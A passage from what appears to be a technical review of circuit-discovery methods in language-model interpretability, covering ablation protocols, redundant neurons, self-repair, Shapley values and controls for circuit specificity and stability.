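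The choice between units and connections had a much larger effect. In the largest model, the core got 12.4% of answers right when the team kept only its own connections, and 97.4% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. For the IOI circuit, testing connections gave the higher score instead. Extra connections can carry signals that support the answer or suppress it, so neither test is always the stricter one. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as connections should be tested by cutting connections.

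### A head that matters only under zero ablation

In a small experiment from 2026, the conclusion about a single attention head reversed with the replacement value. The experiment looked at an SAE feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences in which two tokens A and B appear together and A later returns, so that the model should predict B. Ablating heads in the same layer changed the feature's activation as follows:

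| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but none of these heads appears to under mean ablation. The 57% drop must therefore come from removing head 3's average output.

Head 3 may still matter, because the means came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition about equally strongly in each one, mean ablation leaves that signal in place. Means from similar sequences *without* a repetition would show whether the head detects repetition or only adds a constant that the feature depends on. These effect sizes also come from one layer and one training run of the SAE. Ablating head 6 reduced a related feature by about 30% under both methods, so the two don't always conflict.

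### Results that hold under several protocols

Large effects can survive a change of replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy on these shifted sums to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The result was the same whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values chosen separately for each prompt.

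Some methods are also less sensitive to the choice of ablation value than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding the backup heads that take over in the IOI task, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. The paper's own ranking, which takes joint ablations into account, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across zeros, means, resampled values and random noise. For neuron circuits, Li and Subramani's conclusions were the same whether they used zero or mean ablation.

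### Matching the protocol to the question

The evidence above supports choosing the protocol from the question before running the search:

| Question | Replacement value | What to ablate |
|---|---|---|
| What does the behaviour require if the rest of the network is gone? | Zero | Complement |
| Which units distinguish one prompt from another within a task? | Mean over prompts balanced between the possible answers | Complement |
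| Which units carry one particular difference, such as singular or plural? | Counterfactual that changes only that | Complement for sufficiency, circuit for necessity |
| How does the circuit perform when the rest carries no information about the input? | Many resampled values, with the outputs averaged | Complement |
| Does the model need these units? | Optimal constants, or several values | Circuit |
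| Are these connections sufficient? | As the question requires | Every connection and position not in the circuit |
| Is the explanation of each unit's role correct? | Activations from inputs that should be equivalent according to the explanation | Circuit and complement |

The last row describes causal scrubbing, a stricter test that a team at Redwood Research proposed in 2022. To test the claim that a unit detects even numbers, the experimenter replaces its activation on one even number with its activation on another, which shouldn't change the output if the claim is true.

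To make an ablation result reproducible, a paper has to state:

- the exact model, the candidate units and the parts of the network that stay intact;
- whether the ablation removes units or connections, and at which token positions;
- the replacement value, the prompts it comes from, their number, and whether each position has its own value;
- whether the experiment destroys or restores the signal, and in the circuit or its complement;
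- the score, its baseline, the order of averaging and dividing, and the spread over prompts;
- any difference between the protocol for the search and the protocol for the test.

For a neuron circuit, this can fit in a short paragraph. An invented example:

> We searched the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B (base), treating a neuron at each token position as a separate unit and leaving attention intact. We replaced each neuron outside the circuit with its mean at that position over 300 prompts, half of them singular. We used the same means in the search and the test. To calculate faithfulness, we averaged the circuit's logit difference over 40 new prompts, subtracted the average with all neurons ablated, and divided by the same quantity for the full model. We also report the median and quartiles of the ratios for individual prompts.

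Once the replacement values are available, repeating the final test with a second value takes only one more forward pass per prompt. If the two scores differ, the experimenter should test that difference on the same prompts instead of checking whether each score is significant on its own.

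## Redundant neurons and the limits of removing them one at a time

Removing an important neuron can have no effect if another neuron supplies the same signal. A better replacement value or score doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from removing neurons one at a time.

### Either neuron, or both together

Suppose neurons $A$ and $B$ each have an activation of 1 on some prompt and 0 after ablation. The logit difference could depend on them in three ways:

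| Neurons ablated | OR: $4\max(A,B)$ | AND: $4AB$ | Sum: $2A+2B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $A$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $B$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single effects added up | 0 | 8 | 4 |

In the OR case, removing either neuron alone has zero effect, although removing both destroys the behaviour. In the AND case, removing either neuron alone causes the full drop of 4, so the two effects add up to 8, twice the largest possible drop.

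Both errors distort a ranking of neurons by their individual effects. For example, five neurons might produce a logit difference of $4\max(A,B) + 3CD + 2E$, where each variable is 1 if its neuron is active and 0 if it is removed. The logit difference is 9 when all five are active. Removing only $C$ or only $D$ lowers it by 3, removing only $E$ lowers it by 2, and removing only $A$ or only $B$ leaves it unchanged.

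| Neurons kept | Chosen by single effects | Faithfulness | Best choice | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C$ | 0.00 | $A$ | 0.44 |
| 2 | $C, D$ | 0.33 | $A, E$ | 0.67 |
| 3 | $C, D, E$ | 0.56 | $A, C, D$ | 0.78 |
| 4 | $C, D, E, A$ | 1.00 | $C, D, E, A$ | 1.00 |

The OR pair contributes more than anything else but ranks last, tied with every neuron that does nothing. In a real model, that tie could include hundreds of thousands of neurons. $C$ ranks first but is useless without $D$. Even the perfectly faithful four-neuron circuit leaves out $B$, so removing the circuit still leaves 4 of the 9 points. Such redundancy may explain why completeness lagged behind faithfulness for words like "mirror" in the sparse transformer.

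Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring neurons one at a time in a run on a counterfactual input has the opposite weakness. It finds both members of an OR but neither of an AND, for the same reason that a greedy search starting from an empty circuit misses neurons that work only together.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify connections between components in GPT-2 small. They ran each search method in both directions, ablating and restoring, and labelled a connection AND if only the ablating search found it, OR if only the restoring search did, and additive if both did. On the IOI task, the connections in an OR came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those in an AND typically came from components with different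 functions, which is good evidence for the labels. Removing a single OR connection also changed the output very little, but this partly follows from the definition. The labels are reliable only if both searches return about the same number of connections, because otherwise additive connections are misclassified.

OR structures also help explain why repeated searches find different circuits. Which branch of an OR is kept depends on the search order in a greedy search and on the starting values in a learned mask. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 5,000 connections that a learned mask found from different random seeds. On average, two circuits differed by about 510 more connections when the search only ablated than when it also restored. Faithfulness scores were about the same either way, so they wouldn't have revealed the problem.

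### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied the same difficulty long before neural networks. On the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends causally on another if it wouldn't have happened without it. A single ablation applies this test to a neuron. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates where the test fails with a standard example of overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw broke it.

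In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Backup attention heads work the same way. A researcher who knows the main head can remove it and see which heads take over. Redundant components are harder to find in overdetermination, where several are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If removing any single one appears to do no harm, the researcher has no known cause to start from.

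In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several units push towards the same answer, their effects often add, so each one remains detectable. He still rejected the view that missing a few causes is acceptable, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and a search would then systematically miss the causes of those kinds.

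A neuron can also affect a later neuron without affecting the output. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. A published circuit in Pythia-70M contained a feature that continues numbered lists, with no earlier features feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers and others that detect lists of numbers.

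### Finding groups of neurons

Testing every group of neurons is impossible, so a search needs some way to propose groups that doesn't depend on single ablations. Shilov and colleagues used neurons that repeatedly become important together. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and half from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus roughly half a million chosen for particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by

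$$a_j = \left|\, h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's most probable next token. This is the absolute attribution score for zero ablation, so redundancy can lower it. But the team kept the top five neurons in each layer however small their scores were, which gives redundant neurons a better chance than a fixed threshold would.

They then built a graph with neurons as nodes and linked pairs that made the top five on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A link required at least five shared prompts and a z-score (the excess over the expected count, in standard deviations) of at least 8. For example, two unrelated neurons that each made the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts would share about 10 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. They would need to share about 35 to be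 linked.

Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for community detection, to divide the graph into groups of strongly linked neurons. A resolution setting controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. Each run assigns a neuron to only one group, so they pooled the groups from six resolution settings to allow overlaps. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

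They tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using zero ablation at the last token. For each group, they tried different subsets of the layers it spans. A group counted as explaining those layers' contribution to a prediction only if it passed three tests in the same layers:

| Test | MLP neurons ablated in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
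| Layer necessity | All, except "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All, except the group and "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

Some group of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least four layers for 8.7%, and at least twelve for 3.3%, with the rest of the network left running. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough to explain a layer for 6.7% of prompts.

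Shilov and colleagues compare the 10.3% with about 3% for a random baseline, but the baseline comes from a separate, smaller experiment that used one million prompts for discovery. In that experiment, the real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the baseline groups covered 2.91%. The team made the baseline groups by taking groups that had already explained at least one prompt and shuffling their neurons between groups within each layer, rather than by drawing neurons at random from the model. The shuffling preserved every group's size and layers.

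All the neurons in the shuffled baseline came from successful groups, so beating it shows that the grouping matters. However, if a group has a single neuron in some layer and passes the tests only in that layer, shuffling moves that neuron to another group, where it can pass again. Some of the 2.91%, and some of the real groups' coverage, may come from neurons that work alone. Coverage of four or more layers is better evidence for groups.

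The same experiment tested the attribution score. Ranking neurons by activation size alone gave 2.72% coverage, slightly less than the shuffled groups, and ranking by gradient alone gave 6.31%.

### All 64 subsets of one group

The six-neuron group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an" shows how much redundancy a group can contain. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, compared with 3.15 for removing almost every MLP neuron in their six layers. The other neurons in those layers apparently make the prediction worse once the six are gone.

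Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency. They ablated the other MLP neurons in the six layers, apart from the "always on" ones, and tried all $2^6 = 64$ subsets of the group. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
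| All except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| Only 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons does not raise the divergence above 0.07, and the six individual effects add up to less than 0.1. Removing all six together raises the divergence by 4.5. The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it while the other five remain has almost no effect, so a ranking by single removals would miss the strongest neuron in the group.

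Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The layer numbers suggest overdetermination rather than preemption. Layer 14 is the last of the six, so removing its neuron can't change the activations of the other five, which the model has already computed. The later layers can't produce the behaviour on their own either, because the prediction fails when all six neurons are removed. So the other five neurons must already have been sending enough of the signal. This looks like the case that Mueller (2024) said was missing, although the experiment ran with most of the six layers' MLP neurons set to zero.

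A group of seven neurons in four layers that copies a name from earlier in the text behaves very differently. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This increase doesn't show whether that neuron can do nearly all of the copying by itself or whether the copying also requires other neurons in the group, as in a logical AND. Testing this would require keeping only that neuron and removing the other six.

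### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a network can also respond to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they compared the direct effect (what the layer adds to the answer's logit if everything after it stays fixed) with the total effect (what an ablation measures). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although we might expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

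Two effects partly compensated for the ablation of an attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less once that answer had lost support. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables units during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

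The same ablation result means different things under the two mechanisms. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron always cancels 0.7 of it. Removing the layer also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the layer's net contribution. Now suppose that nothing cancels the layer's contribution, but a backup adds 0.7 when the layer is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the layer was contributing 1.0, and a complete account of the behaviour must include the backup.

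Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text and found that compensation is common but incomplete, and varies greatly from one token to the next. Part of it comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows:

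$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, even though no other unit has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this only a rough indication. Experimenters can exclude the effect of normalisation by freezing $S$ at its original value.

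Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablated attention head. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate varies between prompts. When a head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

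Rushing and Nanda think compensation does only limited harm to circuit searches, because a few units matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. This argument applies only to partial compensation, so it doesn't cover the "an" neurons, where removing any one neuron has almost no effect.

### What changes once the main units are gone

If researchers already know the main units, they can look for backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main units removed, and ranks candidates by the increase. In the OR example, the effect of $B$ rises from 0 to 4 when $A$ is removed. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that measuring a unit only in the intact model can't always reveal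 a backup, by constructing a backup and an irrelevant unit with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect.

On IOI prompts, removing three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them along with eight known backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Removing the three heads while freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered it by 0.57 more than removing the three heads alone. The backups therefore compensate by changing their outputs. Their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were already active before the removal.

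Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is a constant connection that the ablation makes visible. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal from those core neurons on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For a later unit $r$, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

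$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight that opposes the core's signal all the time, and weakening the core reduces the opposition. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump.

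On their scale, zero ablation can also move a neuron far from neutral. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 5, and each unit of activation is one step of $\lambda$, so setting the neuron to zero means $\lambda = -5$. This is far beyond the value for the opposite answer and outside the range from −1 to 1 where the straight line holds.

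Ahmad and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their claim that this is a single explanation for self-repair. Most of the evidence comes from one task, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. A straight line also can't describe the "an" group, where the effect of removing a neuron depends heavily on which others remain.

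### Shapley values

A more general remedy is to measure a neuron's effect in every possible context and take an average. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the winnings of a team among its players this way. For $n$ neurons, let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the neurons in set $S$ are intact. Neuron $j$ then gets

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

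where $N$ is the set of all the neurons. This is the average gain from restoring neuron $j$ if we start with everything ablated and restore the neurons in a random order.

The OR example has two orders. If $A$ comes first, it adds 4 and $B$ adds nothing. If $B$ comes first, the gains are reversed. Each neuron gets $(4 + 0)/2 = 2$, so neither looks irrelevant any more, and the values add up to the full 4.

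The AND pair also gets 2 each, because whichever neuron comes second adds the whole 4. Shapley values therefore can't show whether a circuit needs one of the neurons or both. The interaction between the two neurons does separate the cases:

$$I_{AB} = \text{effect of removing both} - \text{effect of } A - \text{effect of } B$$

This is $4 - 0 - 0 = 4$ for the OR, $4 - 4 - 4 = -4$ for the AND, and 0 for a plain sum. In the network with five neurons, the Shapley values are 2 for $A$, $B$ and $E$ and 1.5 for $C$ and $D$. A ranking by these values no longer leaves out the OR pair, but it may include both $A$ and $B$ when one would be enough.

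Exact Shapley values require a score for all $2^n$ subsets of neurons. They are usually estimated by sampling random orders, but a single order through Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons takes that many forward passes per prompt, and one order isn't enough. Each member of the OR pair contributes 0 or 4 with equal chance in a random order, so even 100 orders, or 46 million passes, would leave a standard error of 0.2 on a true value of 2. Measuring the interactions of all pairs would take about 105 billion passes per prompt.

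Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced the computation needed to estimate Shapley values by using a bandit algorithm, which adapts its sampling to find the neurons with the largest values quickly. Their "neurons" were whole filters in image classifiers. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image classifier. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses Shapley values in network-testing software to find the neurons most responsible for changes in a prediction.

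Computing exact values for individual neurons in a language model is practical only after another method has produced a short list. For the six "an" neurons, the exact values can be computed from the 64 subsets that Shilov and colleagues tested.

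## Controls for specificity and stability

High faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, and any set of neurons that includes everything a task depends on has a faithfulness of 1 on that task. Suppose a behaviour depends on exactly ten neurons. A random 90% of the model's neurons includes all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and a random 99% includes them with probability 90%. Necessity tests have a similar weakness, because every task depends on some of the same units. Any circuit that contains those units will pass, including many circuits for unrelated tasks.

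Each of these controls rules out a different uninteresting reason for a good score:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random set of the same size and type | Any set this large would do as well |
| Another task's circuit | The units serve every task |
| New prompts and new versions of the task | The circuit only fits the prompts used to find it |
| Repeated searches on resampled prompts | Chance decided which units the search picked |
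| Random or worst-case subsets of the complement | The ablated units happened to cancel out |

### Random sets and other tasks' circuits

Li and Subramani applied the first two controls to six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They used the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B.

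For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the units by integrated gradients or RelP and took the top $K$%. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least $P$% of these 1,000 sets. They did this separately with components and with MLP neurons as the units. Their main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50$.

To measure necessity, they compared removing the circuit with removing a random control of the same size from outside it:

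$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For components, the control was also supposed to have the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of heads. An exact match was often impossible. For example, the addition circuit found with integrated gradients in that model contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control. Some of the measured necessity of component circuits may therefore be damage that removing any large group of MLP blocks would cause. Neuron circuits leave plenty of neurons for the control, and an experimenter can also match the number in each layer.

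A random control can't detect general-purpose units, since a random set is unlikely to contain many of them. For this, Li and Subramani removed the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, then

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit is no more damaging to it than another task's circuit. The averages, with the gap in percentage points of accuracy, were:

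| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six integrated gradients circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Even components that belong to only one task's circuit weren't specific to that task, except for addition. Removing the components unique to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

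The near-zero gap may partly be a floor effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of components includes 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks on average. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, so ablating one circuit can do little more damage than ablating another. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models contain far more heads, and the gaps there were about 13 points, compared with close to zero in the other three models.

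Neuron circuits passed both controls on most tasks but not on IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. In a test with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features shared by IOI prompts did not hurt performance, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt, which may explain the IOI result.

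### Whether the same neurons recur

Li and Subramani also asked how much of each prompt's circuit $C_i$ belongs to the task's circuit $S_P$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

With integrated gradients, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. With RelP, it was 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. Raising $P$ to 85% reduced neuron reuse to practically zero. The researchers conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

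Although 3.9% is low, it is far more than chance would produce. If each prompt picked 10% of the neurons at random, essentially none would appear in half of 1,000 prompts. Much of the behaviour also depends on these few recurring neurons, since removing them produces the necessity of 0.49.

The other 96% may be mostly noise from the low end of the ranking. The top 10% of neurons is at least 22,900 neurons per prompt, over 100 times the size of the agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found. Even the smallest setting, 1%, keeps more than 2,000. Reuse was also low at that setting, but this doesn't measure how often a prompt's top 200 neurons recur.

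SAE features also combined high specificity with low reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, with 226 units instead of 2,242, but most of this difference could come from how Li and Subramani selected the units. They took the top 10% of only those features that had a score on a given prompt (10,700 to 31,100 features), but 10% of all 239,616 neurons.

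Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends heavily on how the researcher ranks them. Li and Subramani compared the two methods' circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.16 for neuron circuits, which means two sets of equal size would share about 28% of their units. For component circuits it was 0.23, well below the 0.56 between integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks. Yet both methods' neuron circuits were necessary and specific, so two largely different sets of neurons can pass the same controls.

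### New prompts and new versions of a task

Testing on held-out prompts rules out a circuit that only works on the prompts used to find it. But if both sets of prompts follow the same template, the circuit may still depend on the template.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 versions of four tasks in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The versions of a task differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, IOI sentences could have two or three people, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each version, usually the top 5% of connections between components, and tested it on another version. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

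Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In total, 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded, but some failures were severe. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. In the Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

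If a circuit transfers in only one direction, one version of the task may need only part of what the other needs. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what a researcher calls one task.

High faithfulness doesn't reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by combining addition and entity binding prompts in equal numbers and searching for a single circuit:

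| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit does well on both tasks because it contains parts of both mechanisms. All but 2% of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

Their remedy is to group prompts by attribution scores before searching, then find one circuit per group. This separated different tasks completely and mostly separated the seven pairs of versions that failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Such groups might also explain some of the low reuse of neurons, since neurons that recur within groups could still fall below the 50% threshold for the whole task.

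### Repeating the search on resampled data

A unit's attribution score is an average over prompts, so a different sample of prompts can give a different ranking. Suppose two neurons near the cut-off have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05, and each neuron's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation equal to its average. If the two scores vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts will rank the neurons in the wrong order more than a third of the time. A sample of 10,000 prompts will do so about once in 3,000 samples.

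Variation of this size is realistic. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its average. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

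Researchers tested stability by repeating whole searches with attribution patching and integrated gradients in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. In one test, they bootstrapped the original prompts, resampling them with replacement. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts.

| Source of variation | Average Jaccard index between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
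|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The gap between the first two rows is puzzling, because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset. The paraphrasing row also omits subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks. The safest reading is that circuits from the same model can differ a good deal when only the sample changes.

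Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though they describe this threshold as tentative. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their connections.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On IOI in the chat-tuned Llama model, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the typical circuit. But the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is unsurprising. Stability is most informative for circuits that have already passed a faithfulness test. A search for neuron circuits can also report how often each neuron appears, in addition to a single index, to distinguish a stable core from neurons that appear only in some runs.

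### When several circuits are equally good

More prompts can reduce sampling noise, but they can't produce a single answer if several different circuits meet the criteria equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to test every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In that network, 85 different circuits still gave the right answer every time when everything outside the circuit was deleted. On average, there were more than 500 consistent ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons.

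The number of explanations grew quickly with the width of the network, but fell when the network had to learn more gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are far wider but also learn many more behaviours, so we can't tell from the toy results how ambiguous their circuits are. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which makes it an easy test to pass.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 has more than one circuit for the same task. They found one circuit of connections with a learned mask, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For indirect object identification (IOI), they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either circuit intact and the remaining connections zero-ablated, the model scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 connections,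 a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits. They do seem to form a common core, though most of each circuit lies outside it. By chance alone, no connection would appear in all 20, and the model got more than 90% of the answers right using only those 11. Chen and colleagues, however, take the small overlap as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

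They reduced the core to three connections, which still gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. These lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head suppresses the names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, it should attend equally to every earlier word and so suppress the repeated name twice as strongly as the correct one, leaving the correct name ahead. If this explanation is right, the small circuit finds the answer in a different way from the full model, where this head normally suppresses the correct name.

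Chen and colleagues also argue that the core is dispensable. They split the task by the order of the names and still found good circuits with all three connections barred. But in each half, the correct name is always in the same place, either first or second, so a circuit could solve that half by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated.

A stricter target for the search makes circuits more reproducible. With one mask-learning method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when the circuits only had to produce the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's full output distribution. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to predict or control a behaviour, because any circuit that works will do, but someone who claims that a particular set of neurons is *the* mechanism has to rule out the alternatives.

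### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these controls into statistical tests. Three compare a circuit with an ideal:

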